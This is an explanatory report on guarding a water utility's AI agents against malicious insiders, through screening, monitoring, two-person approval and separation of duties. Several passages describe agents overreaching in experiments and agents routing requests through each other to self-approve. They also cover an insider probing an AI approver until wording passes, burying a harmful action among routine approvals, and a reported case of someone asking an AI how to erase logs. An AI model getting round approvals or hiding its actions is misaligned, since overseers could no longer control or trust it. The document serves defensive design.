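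Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for personal or political reasons. In their example, though, Gandhi had a decent reason to reject the proposal, which would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect because of his religion. A utility can avoid choosing between security and fair treatment by applying the same limits to everyone in a post, including the supervising operator whom everybody trusts. Their guide is a collection of failures, so it cannot show how many organisations trusted their staff just as much and came to no harm.

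### Screening 2,000 people or 12

Suppose an infrastructure owner screens 2,000 staff, two of whom are malicious. The screen catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it will flag 1.8 malicious employees (0.9 × 2) and about 100 innocent ones (0.05 × 1,998), so fewer than 2% of the people it flags are malicious. A manager who heard only that the screen was "90% accurate" would probably expect a much higher share.

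If malice is as common among the example utility's 12 people as among the 2,000, at one in 1,000, then a flag is still wrong more than 98% of the time when only the 12 are screened. There is a 98.8% chance that none of them is malicious. But one round of screening now produces 0.6 flags on average instead of 102, so the utility has time to investigate each one properly.

Having an investigator review everyone the screen flags greatly reduces the number of innocent people wrongly condemned. Suppose the investigator also recognises 90% of malicious people, wrongly condemns only 1% of innocent ones, and makes mistakes independently of the screen. About 62% of the people who fail both stages would then be malicious, though the two stages together would catch only 81% of malicious people, compared with 90% for the screen alone. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because an investigator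 who knows that the screen has flagged somebody may look for reasons to agree.

Frequent screening brings the false flags back. If the utility ran the same screen every month, and each month's errors were independent, an innocent person would have a 46% chance of at least one flag within a year (1 − 0.95^12), so five or six of the 12 would be flagged. In practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as someone who works odd hours because of a sick child. Fewer innocent people would then come under suspicion, but each of them would be flagged more often.

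The 12 people are also too few to test the screen on. The expected number of malicious people among them is 0.012, so the utility could run the screen for decades without learning whether the 90% figure was correct.

### Watching people at work

Nuclear plants rely heavily on colleagues to notice warning signs. Under the nuclear rule on eCFR, everyone in the programme takes training in what to look for, passes an examination, and must report questionable behaviour by others. This depends on people seeing one another. At the example utility, one supervising operator works each shift, and agents have replaced the colleagues who might have noticed that he had stopped sleeping or was talking about revenge. The nuclear rule partly addresses this problem by requiring supervisors to interview anyone they don't interact with often enough to form an opinion, but a yearly interview seems too infrequent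 for people who work alone at night.

Colleagues who notice warning signs may not act on them effectively. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of peers and supervisors. Bunn and Sagan attribute the Army's failure to act partly to its record-keeping. The Army kept detailed files on each officer locally and destroyed them when the officer moved on. The evaluations that did follow Hasan consisted of standard yes-or-no questions and an overall rating, and all of them were positive. Removing an officer was also slow and troublesome, and the Army was short of psychiatrists.

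The same incentive is stronger at a utility with 12 authorised people. Suspending one of the eight shift operators leaves a gap in the rota, and perhaps only two people know how to write the standing instructions. A manager will therefore be inclined to give a worrying colleague the benefit of the doubt. Training a few more people than the rota needs would make it easier to act on a warning, but it would also increase the number of people who can instruct the agents.

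Software can monitor operators when no colleagues are present. Older monitoring relied on fixed rules and on staff reading logs by hand, according to a 2025 paper on AI in insider-risk management by INSA, a US association for the intelligence and national security sector. Newer tools typically learn each person's usual pattern of logins, file transfers and commands, then score departures from it. INSA quotes an industry survey in which 83% of organisations reported at least one insider attack in the past year. Because that figure counts organisations rather than people, it can't be used as the base rate in a screening calculation.

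There is little public evidence that these tools find real insiders. Researchers often test them on artificial records from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, because employers rarely release real ones. One widely used version contains 70 malicious users among 1,000, a rate 70 times higher than the one assumed above. At that rate, about 58% of the people flagged by a screen that catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would be malicious, compared with under 2% for the 2,000 staff. A tool that does well in a published test can therefore still give a real security team mostly false alarms.

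The usual signals would also be weak at the example utility, because a malicious supervising operator would log in at the normal time, from the normal desk, and type instructions to the agents as usual. The content of those instructions is more informative than the operator's work pattern, but screening instructions is a separate control from monitoring employees.

Monitoring can do harm even when nobody is accused of anything. A 2022 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues, covering 94 samples of workers, found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance and some evidence that it increased stress. Thiel and colleagues gave 200 US workers a set of tasks and found that the half who were told they were under surveillance were more likely to cheat. They argue that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own conduct. Neither result concerns sabotage, and an employer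 might accept some extra stress in return for a safer water supply, but both results undermine the assumption that more surveillance can only help. Ravid and colleagues also found that workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

It therefore makes sense for the utility to monitor what people do to the agents and leave their private lives alone as far as possible. In the Akhter case, the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* describes a warning sign that was visible in what he did on the system. On 1 February 2025, more than two weeks before the deletions, Sohaib Akhter searched a federal agency's database for one complainant's password and gave it to his brother. A rule that flagged such searches would not have required anyone to guess his mood. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding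 and Countering Insider Threats* argues for the opposite emphasis, on human factors and social science over pure technology. That approach better explains why people turn against their employers, which matters more for preventing harm than for catching it.

People who come under suspicion need protection too. The nuclear-plant rule gives anyone who loses access the right to hear the grounds, supply further information and obtain an impartial internal review, though access stays suspended in the meantime. It also requires vetting for the people who handle the personal files. Whoever monitors the 12 people at the example utility will know about their debts and illnesses, which a blackmailer could use against them. Bunn and Sagan give a reason to extend the vetting to guards, who committed 41% of the insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear sites.

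### Help for people in difficulty

An employee with gambling debts or a sick parent will hide the problem if admitting it would cost them their job. The Personnel Reliability Program tries to reduce this fear. Under its policy, losing eligibility is not a punishment, grounds for discipline, or a judgment on whether the person suits other work. The example utility could offer something similar by temporarily moving a supervising operator in a crisis to duties without access to the agents, at the same pay. Employees would have to believe the promise, and they would stop believing it if even one colleague asked for help and never got their old post back.

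Bunn and Sagan observe that no background check or monitoring can prevent people from acting to protect their families. Operators facing coercion therefore need a different kind of help. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault could be opened only by two managers together. The managers complied, and the thieves took about £26 million. An older study of major crimes, cited by Bunn and Sagan, found that such tactics frequently succeed.

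Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. An operator who knew of that case might well hesitate to admit afterwards, or even during the night, that someone had forced them to give an instruction. The utility can agree with the police in advance how it will respond to a threat against an employee's family. It could also give each of the 12 a duress signal, such as an alternative login code that alerts security while the screen looks normal. The utility needs to plan carefully what the agents do after such a signal, because a kidnapper may be able to see whether the pumps have stopped.

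### Removing access in time

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Opexus learned of the Akhters' convictions after a client, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, ran its own background check. The company dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the sequence of events almost to the minute.

Opexus disabled Sohaib's account at about 4.50 p.m. but left Muneeb's active. Sohaib tried and failed to log in five minutes later. Muneeb connected at 4.55, and at 4.56 he locked other users out of a government database and gave the command to delete it. At 4.59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs afterwards. By 5.52 he had deleted about 96 databases. Opexus told CyberScoop that it had not handled the dismissals properly.

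Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Some of that fraud was part of a separate scheme involving stolen passwords. A jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. His sentencing was originally scheduled for 9 September. The department's case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 without naming the brother.

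NERC's grid standard gives companies 24 hours after a dismissal to remove remote access. Under that rule, Opexus could have left Muneeb connected until the next morning and still complied. For the most important systems, companies have 30 days to change shared passwords that the person knew. That limit is short enough to have kept out Travnichek, who came back to the Kansas waterworks after about two months, but it would not stop someone who acts in anger as they leave.

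Agents make a short delay more dangerous. Muneeb Akhter needed nearly an hour for 96 databases, whereas the example utility's 40 agents could change all 300 stations in about four minutes. The utility should therefore cut access before the meeting starts. Even after the login is disabled, an open session may keep working and tasks already in the agents' queue will still run, so somebody also has to end the sessions, hold the queued tasks and read through any standing instructions the person wrote.

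The supplier's support engineer is the hardest of the 12 to deal with, because the utility does not employ the engineer and may not hear about a dismissal for weeks. The utility's contract should require the supplier to tell the utility about a dismissal before telling the engineer.

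## Two-person approval of instructions

Vetting will sometimes miss a person who means harm, and it offers little protection when a criminal threatens an honest operator's family. Two-person approval is a safeguard in both cases because it requires two authorised people to each approve an action before it takes effect. It might have saved the turbine at Doel 4, and the example utility does not yet have it.

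### Launch crews and bank clerks

The US Air Force built its Minuteman nuclear missile sites around two-person approval. According to the National Park Service's *Missileers*, two officers shared an underground capsule that nobody could enter alone. Each put a personal padlock on the metal box that held the launch keys, so neither could open it without the other. When an order arrived, both officers checked its code against a secret code in the capsule and had to agree that it was authentic. They then had to turn their keys at the same moment. The key switches were 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. A missile launched only after another capsule or an airborne command post sent a second vote.

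Some early locks on US nuclear weapons also split the code between two people. The combination had five numbers, and one person knew the first three while the other knew the last three.

Banks use a version of two-person approval called maker-checker. The maker enters a payment, and a second employee, the checker, confirms it before the money moves. The software stops anyone from doing both jobs on the same payment. Unlike a launch officer, who had nothing similar to consult, a checker can compare the payment with an invoice or a contract to judge whether there is a good reason for it.

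The two-person rule applied to launch crews but not to the president. In late 1973, while training for a Minuteman crew, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came "from a sane president". The Air Force took him off the course and discharged him in 1975. At his board hearing, the Air Force said that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Two officers could therefore confirm that an order was authentic, but neither had any way to judge whether it was lawful or wise.

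Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that the Personnel Reliability Program screens out people who might launch without an order or might not turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force wanted to exclude people who might refuse because a deterrent is less credible if each crew debates the order first.

At a utility, the second person needs to check an instruction's purpose as well as its authenticity. An insider's instruction is authentic because it comes from an authorised person on the right account, so an approver who confirms only that will approve every harmful instruction the insider sends. Judging the purpose requires independent evidence, such as a work order that the repair crew wrote.

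### Collusion and inattention

Suppose a supervising operator sends a harmful instruction that needs a colleague's approval. Let c be the chance that the colleague colludes or is acting under threat, and d the chance that an honest colleague notices the harm and refuses. The instruction passes with probability

c + (1 − c)(1 − d).

The first term covers a colleague who knowingly approves a harmful instruction, and the second covers an honest colleague who misses the harm. If c = 0.01 and d = 0.9, the probability that a harmful instruction is approved is 0.109. If d falls to 0.3, it rises to 0.703.

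In both cases, nearly all of the risk comes from inattention. Even if vetting reduced c to zero, the results would improve only to 0.1 and 0.7. Inattention also weakens the earlier argument about accomplices, because two-person approval raises the number of willing people a plan needs from one to two only if the second person reads what they approve.

A person who handles 400 approval requests in an eight-hour shift without breaks has 72 seconds to read each one. Whether that is enough depends on what the screen shows and how many requests the person has already seen.

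### How well people check

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the approval screen affects approvers' decisions. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four screens and asked them to approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of them harmful. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an approver can spot the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier step.

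| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

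Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the 95% interval for that gain includes zero. Even the best screen corresponds to a d of about 0.76, and with c = 0.01 it would let through about a quarter of harmful instructions.

The median times were well under 72 seconds, but nobody in the experiment made 400 decisions. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful. At the rate assumed earlier for the example utility, one instruction in 182,500 is seriously harmful, so a colleague could work there for a decade and see only one. A trained water engineer would know the system better than these volunteers knew theirs, which should help, but probably not enough to offset years of seeing nothing wrong.

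A much larger test, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gave worse results. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests.

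Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, and the testers had no project of their own to protect, which gives reason to doubt the exact figure. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss. The formula gives 0.87 if d is 0.136 and 0.95 if d is 0.05, in which case the second person is close to useless.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, helps explain these results. So does approval fatigue, which sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver. Some people stop answering requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling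 files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who only supervise automation gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. An engineer who has spent three years approving pressure changes may no longer know which ones are sensible. The paper recommends rotating people out of the role and keeping them in practice at the underlying work.

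No experiment has measured people through a full shift of approvals, but Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a plausible pattern. In one version, the reviewer catches every harmful request among the first 25 requests, and the catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. Over 400 requests without recovery, this reviewer would catch about 29% of harmful ones, close to the pessimistic case of d = 0.3. Turan assumed this curve and did not fit it to real people. If it is roughly right, sending every action for approval lets more danger through than sending about two thirds of them.

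An insider could exploit this by burying one harmful action among routine ones, an attack that Turan also simulated. When the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it referred 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100. At the example utility, a malicious supervising operator could send a colleague routine, legitimate requests for the first half of the night before submitting a harmful one.

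### What the second person should approve

The example utility's agents can change all 300 stations in about four minutes. If a colleague spent 72 seconds approving each change, the same work would take six hours. The delay would again give colleagues time to ask questions, but it would remove most of the reason for using agents.

The utility could instead require approval earlier. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by setting limits and planning the work with it. People also seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests. Users probably reject many of those plans because they prefer a different design, not because they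 see a danger, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans.

This comparison of the options assumes 50 instructions a day, as before, or about 17 a shift. It also assumes that each instruction leads to an average of 24 physical changes, because the agents adjust about 12 stations and later change them back. Together, these assumptions give the 400 approvals a shift mentioned above.

| What needs a second person | Approvals per shift | What an insider could still do alone |
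|---|---|---|
| A change to the standing instruction | Far fewer than one | Give a harmful one-off instruction |
| The goal and plan of each instruction | About 17 | Spread the harm over several innocent-looking goals |
| A widening of reach beyond 30 stations | Perhaps one | Damage a few important stations |
| Each physical change | 400 | Hide one harmful change among hundreds |

Two-person approval is easiest to apply to changes to the standing instruction. These changes are rare and seldom urgent, so a second person can spend an hour reviewing each one. The review is worth the time because each change affects every later shift.

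A colleague who approves each goal has an average of 28 minutes per request and can answer the question it raises, such as whether there is a repair in the eastern district tonight. Much of this work is planned, so a day-shift engineer could approve it in advance. The approval has to cover the 14 named stations, the pressures and the hours, and fixed software has to hold the agents to them. Otherwise the operator could get approval for one plan and have the agents carry out another. Harm spread over several goals is still hard to see. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers using either of the two most informative screens approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

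If a rule about widening reach applied to each instruction separately, an insider could cover all 300 stations with ten instructions that each covered 30. The utility should instead count all the stations that are outside their normal pressure range at once, whoever asked for the changes. It also needs a short list of stations, such as the one that feeds the hospital, where even a single unusual change requires a second person's approval.

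Individual approval still makes sense for the few physical actions that nobody can reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone. For pumps, the screen could also show how many homes would be affected and the lowest pressure they would have.

This utility should probably require a second person to approve standing instructions, instructions with wide reach and irreversible actions. If it can staff the extra approvals properly, it should probably require them for ordinary goals too. This leaves about one urgent approval a shift, which a tired colleague can still take seriously.

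Setting rules in advance works only if the rules settle whether an action is allowed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands, during which it attempted seven things nobody had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or rejected every action individually and blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. Another group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan added people to the second group after random assignment had ended, and reading private messages is much less serious than draining a reservoir. Still, a utility whose policy is "ask a colleague"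 in most cases may have postponed most of its decisions until a request arrives, which could be at 3 a.m.

### Who draws up the list

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leave the choice of which actions need approval to "system designers or operators", not to agents. If a utility misread "operators" as the person on shift, an insider in that role could decide that their own instructions need no approval. Changing the list of actions that need approval should require two people, at least one of whom is not a supervising operator.

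The law gives infrastructure owners little direction on two-person approval. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two-person verification only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

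The Act also treats AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk. Their users must arrange human oversight, and Mitchell and colleagues note that the Act calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias. However, the Act does not require a second person. One argument for this difference is that a police force can usually wait for a second opinion on a face, while a grid operator may have seconds to prevent a blackout. That argument doesn't apply to rewriting a standing instruction, which can wait until morning.

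### Which colleagues, and how many

If any of the other 11 authorised people may approve an instruction, the insider can choose whom to ask. If each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is. For an insider who would know which one, c is about 0.1 instead of 0.01. Even without an accomplice, the insider can pick a colleague who approves instructions without reading them. The utility should therefore assign the approver by rota or at random.

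Many approval systems use an m-of-n rule, in which an action needs m approvals from a group of n people. The rule is appealing because an action can go ahead even when some of the group are unavailable. If each colleague independently has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, there is an 81% chance that two named colleagues will both answer in that time, but a 97% chance that at least two out of three will.

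The effect on security depends on how carefully people check. The table uses the earlier formula with c = 0.01, assuming that the approvers decide independently and all respond.

| Approvals needed besides the requester's | Chance that harm passes if d = 0.9 | Chance that harm passes if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One named colleague | 0.109 | 0.703 |
| Two named colleagues, both of whom must agree | 0.012 | 0.494 |
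| Any two of three colleagues | 0.033 | 0.788 |

Requiring approval from two of three colleagues is much safer than relying on a single approver if the colleagues are attentive, but less safe if they are inattentive, because the insider needs only two careless people and has three to try. A simple improvement is to let any refusal pause the action until somebody has looked into it, even if the other two have approved.

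People in large groups also tend to leave the work to one another. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports an experiment at Meta with about 12,500 software developers. Assigning each review to one person, chosen at random from the three best candidates, cut the time a change spent in review by 11.6%. Reviewers did not spend significantly less time on each change. The experiment did not measure how many faults they caught, but it supports sending requests to a named person instead of a shared inbox.

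The independence assumed in the table is optimistic. Two colleagues who see the same misleading summary will make the same mistake, so the approver's screen should draw on SCADA readings and work orders rather than the requester's explanation. An approver who reports to the requester may also find it hard to refuse. A shift operator is a weak check on a midnight instruction from the example utility's operations manager, and someone outside that line of management would be better. Criminals can defeat independence by threatening both people, as the Northern Bank kidnappers did. Approvers who work in different places and do not know in advance who will receive a request are harder to coerce together.

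Two-person approval may require more staff than the utility has. It needs eight operators to keep one on duty, so a second person on every shift could mean eight more. The additional staff would need permission only to approve instructions to the agents, not to give them, which limits the extra risk. An on-call engineer at home would be cheaper, but someone who has just woken up and wants to go back to sleep may not read the instructions closely.

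### An AI model as the second approver

An AI model could approve instructions at any hour and keep pace with the agents, and it has no family for a kidnapper to threaten. In Anthropic's study, the company's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people, and its performance did not decline over a session. People stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands the check allowed, so adding human review would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. People did worse on those 116 commands than they did overall, which suggests that the same cases are hard for both.

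Models also seem to be more cautious when they review a task than when they carry it out. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary software through its screens. When asked to review harmful tasks, the underlying models said to stop 62% to 97% of them, depending on the model and its settings. Working as agents, the same models carried out between 16% and 68% of the tasks they had said to stop. A separate review step can therefore catch harmful tasks even if it uses the same model as the agents.

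But a malicious supervising operator is a different problem from the one these checks address. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an outsider's text has hijacked it, or it has goals of its own. None of these is that the user wants the harm. The check looks for dangerous actions that the user has not authorised, but a malicious insider would authorise them. In an early test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

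An organisation can partly correct this. Anthropic lets customers add rules that the check will enforce even against a user's explicit request, and the utility could use one to protect its water-quality alarms. The check also examines each task when one agent hands it to another, because the receiving agent would otherwise treat the task as fully authorised. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the check stops the agent and calls a person, which helps against a persistent insider only if it calls someone other than the insider.

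An AI approver also needs its own access to the facts. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts of company results in which researchers had planted errors. It caught none of the faulty drafts when it could not consult the original accounts, 32% when it could look up one line, 48% with three lines and all of them with nine. An AI approver at the utility that sees only the operator's instruction would be like the reviewer with no lookups.

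An AI approver would have other problems even if the model were excellent. An insider may be able to practise on a copy of it until some wording gets through, and the same wording will probably work again. If one of the two engineers who write the agents' standing instructions can also edit the approver's, that engineer can effectively give both approvals. In the formula, c for an AI approver is the chance that the insider controls it, which may be well above 1% unless different staff manage it.

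The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Anthropic calls its own check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". However, the experiments mostly did not find careful human review.

The evidence favours letting the AI model refuse instructions, but not letting it approve wide-reaching ones alone. It could block obvious harm, approve routine work and send the few important cases to a person, with its reasons. The person may still approve these without enough scrutiny. In Yan's experiment, one group's AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to the group, which approved 46% of the referrals.

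### Emergencies

Requiring two people to approve an instruction can cause harm when only one is available. An emergency override is a recorded procedure that lets one person act without the usual second approval. At the example utility, the operator would state the emergency and name the stations. Fixed software would then grant access to those stations for an hour, alert two people outside the control room, and store a record that the operator cannot edit. An independent reviewer would examine the case the next day.

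An insider can abuse the override by inventing an emergency, or by causing a small one and using the override to fix it. This abuse is easier to hide when operators use the override routinely. Suppose the approver fails to answer in time for one request in ten. If all 17 instructions in a shift need approval, operators will use the override about five times a day, and nobody will investigate each case properly. If only one instruction a shift needs approval, they will use it about twice a week. Keeping the list of instructions that need approval short therefore makes abuse easier to detect, as well as reducing the demands on the approver's attention.

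Staff may bypass a control in advance if they fear it will stop them from acting in a crisis. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command worried about not having the unlocking codes in time, so it set them all to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which does not quite contradict him. If a utility's override is slow and humiliating to use, its staff will probably share a password instead.

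The crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 shows why it matters who can block an override. On 24 March 2015 the captain left the cockpit to use the toilet. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had fitted strong cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. An emergency code let crew outside request entry if the pilots collapsed, but a person inside could block the request, in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal the code. This meant that a pilot alone in the cockpit could also keep the rest of the crew out.

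Within days, the European aviation safety agency recommended that two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times, as US airlines already required. A flight attendant would enter whenever a pilot left. The agency relaxed the recommendation in 2016, letting airlines decide based on their own assessments, and by 2017 the German airlines had dropped the practice. They argued that it added new risks, partly because the cockpit door was open for longer.

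Both positions are reasonable. A flight attendant could have opened the door for the captain, and Lubitz might not have acted in front of a witness. But most flight attendants can't tell a dangerous autopilot setting from a normal one. US Air Force policy for nuclear weapons is stricter and requires each of the two people to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. A security guard sitting beside a utility operator would deter some insiders and could phone for help, but could not judge whether a pressure target was safe.

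Some emergencies are predictable enough that two people can approve the response in advance. For example, they could agree on a plan to isolate a contaminated reservoir, including which valves to close and how to keep the hospital supplied. One operator could then start the plan at 3 a.m. without waiting for a second person. An insider could also start it when there is no contamination, cutting off water to 40,000 homes, but the plan would limit the damage to that.

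One person should also be able to stop the agents and return the stations to conventional control. Stopping is usually safer than continuing, although an insider might do it during a flood or a fire. According to Wiese, several crews in the Minuteman system can act together to override one that tries to block an authorised launch. The utility could similarly let any two authorised people restart the agents, provided neither is the person who stopped them.

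## Separation of duties and limits that no instruction can change

Two-person approval depends on how carefully the second person reads what they are approving. Separation of duties depends less on attention, because the organisation decides in advance which parts of a job one person may hold. Nick Leeson could hide his losses at Barings because he controlled both trading and settlement, which banks normally assign to different people.

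### From two keys to a formal rule

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles for secure computers. One of them, "separation of privilege", favours a lock that needs two keys over a lock that needs one. Once different people or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock (quoted in Shostack, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*).

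David Clark and David Wilson applied accounting practices to computer security in 1987. They argued that armies mainly want computers to keep secrets, while businesses mainly want them to keep records correct. In their model, staff can change important data only through certified programs, and nobody may run a program they certified. The model divides each transaction between people, so that the clerk who orders goods does not also pay for them.

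An organisation can enforce this division through fixed roles or case by case. Under fixed (static) separation, nobody with permission to order goods may also pay for them. Under case-by-case (dynamic) separation, a clerk may order one delivery and pay for another, and the software blocks the clerk only from doing both for the same delivery. Fixed separation is easier to audit because an auditor only has to read the list of permissions. Case-by-case separation needs fewer people, but the software has to record who did what.

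The rule itself is short. For two conflicting duties A and B, let A(x) be the set of people who performed A on item x, and B(x) the set who performed B on it. Then for every item

A(x) ∩ B(x) = ∅,

which means that nobody belongs to both sets. If one engineer at the example utility writes a standing instruction and the other publishes it, the rule holds, and they can swap places for the next one.

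Fixed separation normally prevents one person from completing both steps of a transaction, but it can fail when people change jobs. A clerk who orders goods in March and moves to the payments office in April could pay for the March order without holding both permissions at once. Case-by-case separation can also fail if the software tracks only one login session. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues, in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, designed rules for conflicts that span several sessions. Without such rules, a supervising operator might request a change on Monday and approve it on Tuesday.

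Clark and Wilson's model did not cover every way that businesses already separated duties. Nash and Poland found that a widely used product for protecting financial transactions enforced a sensible form of separation but did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules. The example utility will need both this form and Clark and Wilson's, because it has too few people to assign every duty permanently.

### Two agents that obey the same person

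Suppose one AI agent at a utility proposes pressure changes and another checks them. The agents have different accounts, so software that compares accounts finds no overlap. But if the same operator instructs both agents, one person has performed both duties. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an industry analysis according to which a human cannot approve their own request, but agents can, "by routing through each other".

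The utility therefore has to apply the rule to people. Let h(a) be the set of people whose instructions agent a was following when it acted, and let h of a group of agents be all the people behind any of them. The rule becomes

h(A(x)) ∩ h(B(x)) = ∅.

This rule is hard to satisfy if taken strictly. Agents follow standing instructions as well as one-off ones, so h(a) includes the engineers who wrote the standing instructions. If the same two engineers wrote them for all 40 agents, every pair of agents breaks the rule. Someone other than those engineers should therefore write the standing instructions for any agent that checks other agents, as with an AI approver.

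The utility also needs records to work out h(a). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways in which an organisation can fail to connect an agent to an accountable person. Several people may share the agent's account, the agent may serve several people without recording whose task it is doing, or the identity system may not link agents to people at all. An orchestrating agent that takes instructions from 12 people is especially vulnerable to the second failure. The framework recommends giving every agent a named owner, who can answer for its configuration. But a colleague may give a harmful instruction while the owner is away, so the records should also name the person who gave each task.

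*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on agents' permissions. It argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confine it to what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably allow all three.

Adding agents does not necessarily divide power. To measure how power is divided, *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing et al., 2026) finds the smallest groups of participants that can bring about an outcome. If a bank's case handler can pay a client directly, the smallest group has one member. If a payment reviewer must agree, it has two. Adding a second case handler with direct payment access leaves the smallest group size at one, but two participants can now each pay alone. The paper calls this replicating authority rather than separating it.

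They applied the measure to 13 configurations of three programming agents, using a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the work folder. In two modes of OpenAI's Codex, the main agent could achieve 53% of the possible outcomes alone and needed a reviewer for the rest. In "Full Access" mode, it needed no reviewer. Another agent, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts its editing tool but not its command line, which it can use to make the same edits. It could achieve the same 537 outcomes in that mode as in its normal one, although an owner who read only the modes' names would expect a difference.

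In one of the two Codex modes that need a reviewer, the reviewer is a model, and Chen and colleagues count it as a separate participant. Counting it separately makes sense for catching an agent's mistakes, but it overstates the protection against an insider who controls both the reviewer and the main agent.

### Authority that shrinks along a chain

When an orchestrating agent passes on a task, it also passes on some permission to act. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, tests whether that permission stays within what the user granted. Under its definition, an agent may copy or narrow the authority it received but never widen it. Preparing an action also does not authorise it. For example, an agent that has worked out how to drain a tank for cleaning still needs permission to drain it.

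*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes software outside the agents that calculates what each participant may do. Each participant has a scope that lists the resources it may touch, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may use, and the combinations of actions it may not take. When one participant passes authority to the next, the software allows only what both scopes permit and forbids everything that either scope forbids.

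For the night-time repair, the supervising operator has authority over 300 stations, but the task covers only 14. An agent responsible for half of the task may set pressures at seven stations and do nothing else. If somebody hijacks that agent, the damage is limited to those seven stations. Muruaga proves that the set of resources within reach can never grow from one step to the next, provided that the software carries forward what earlier participants have already used. The scheme also gave the expected result in all 99 test scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps.

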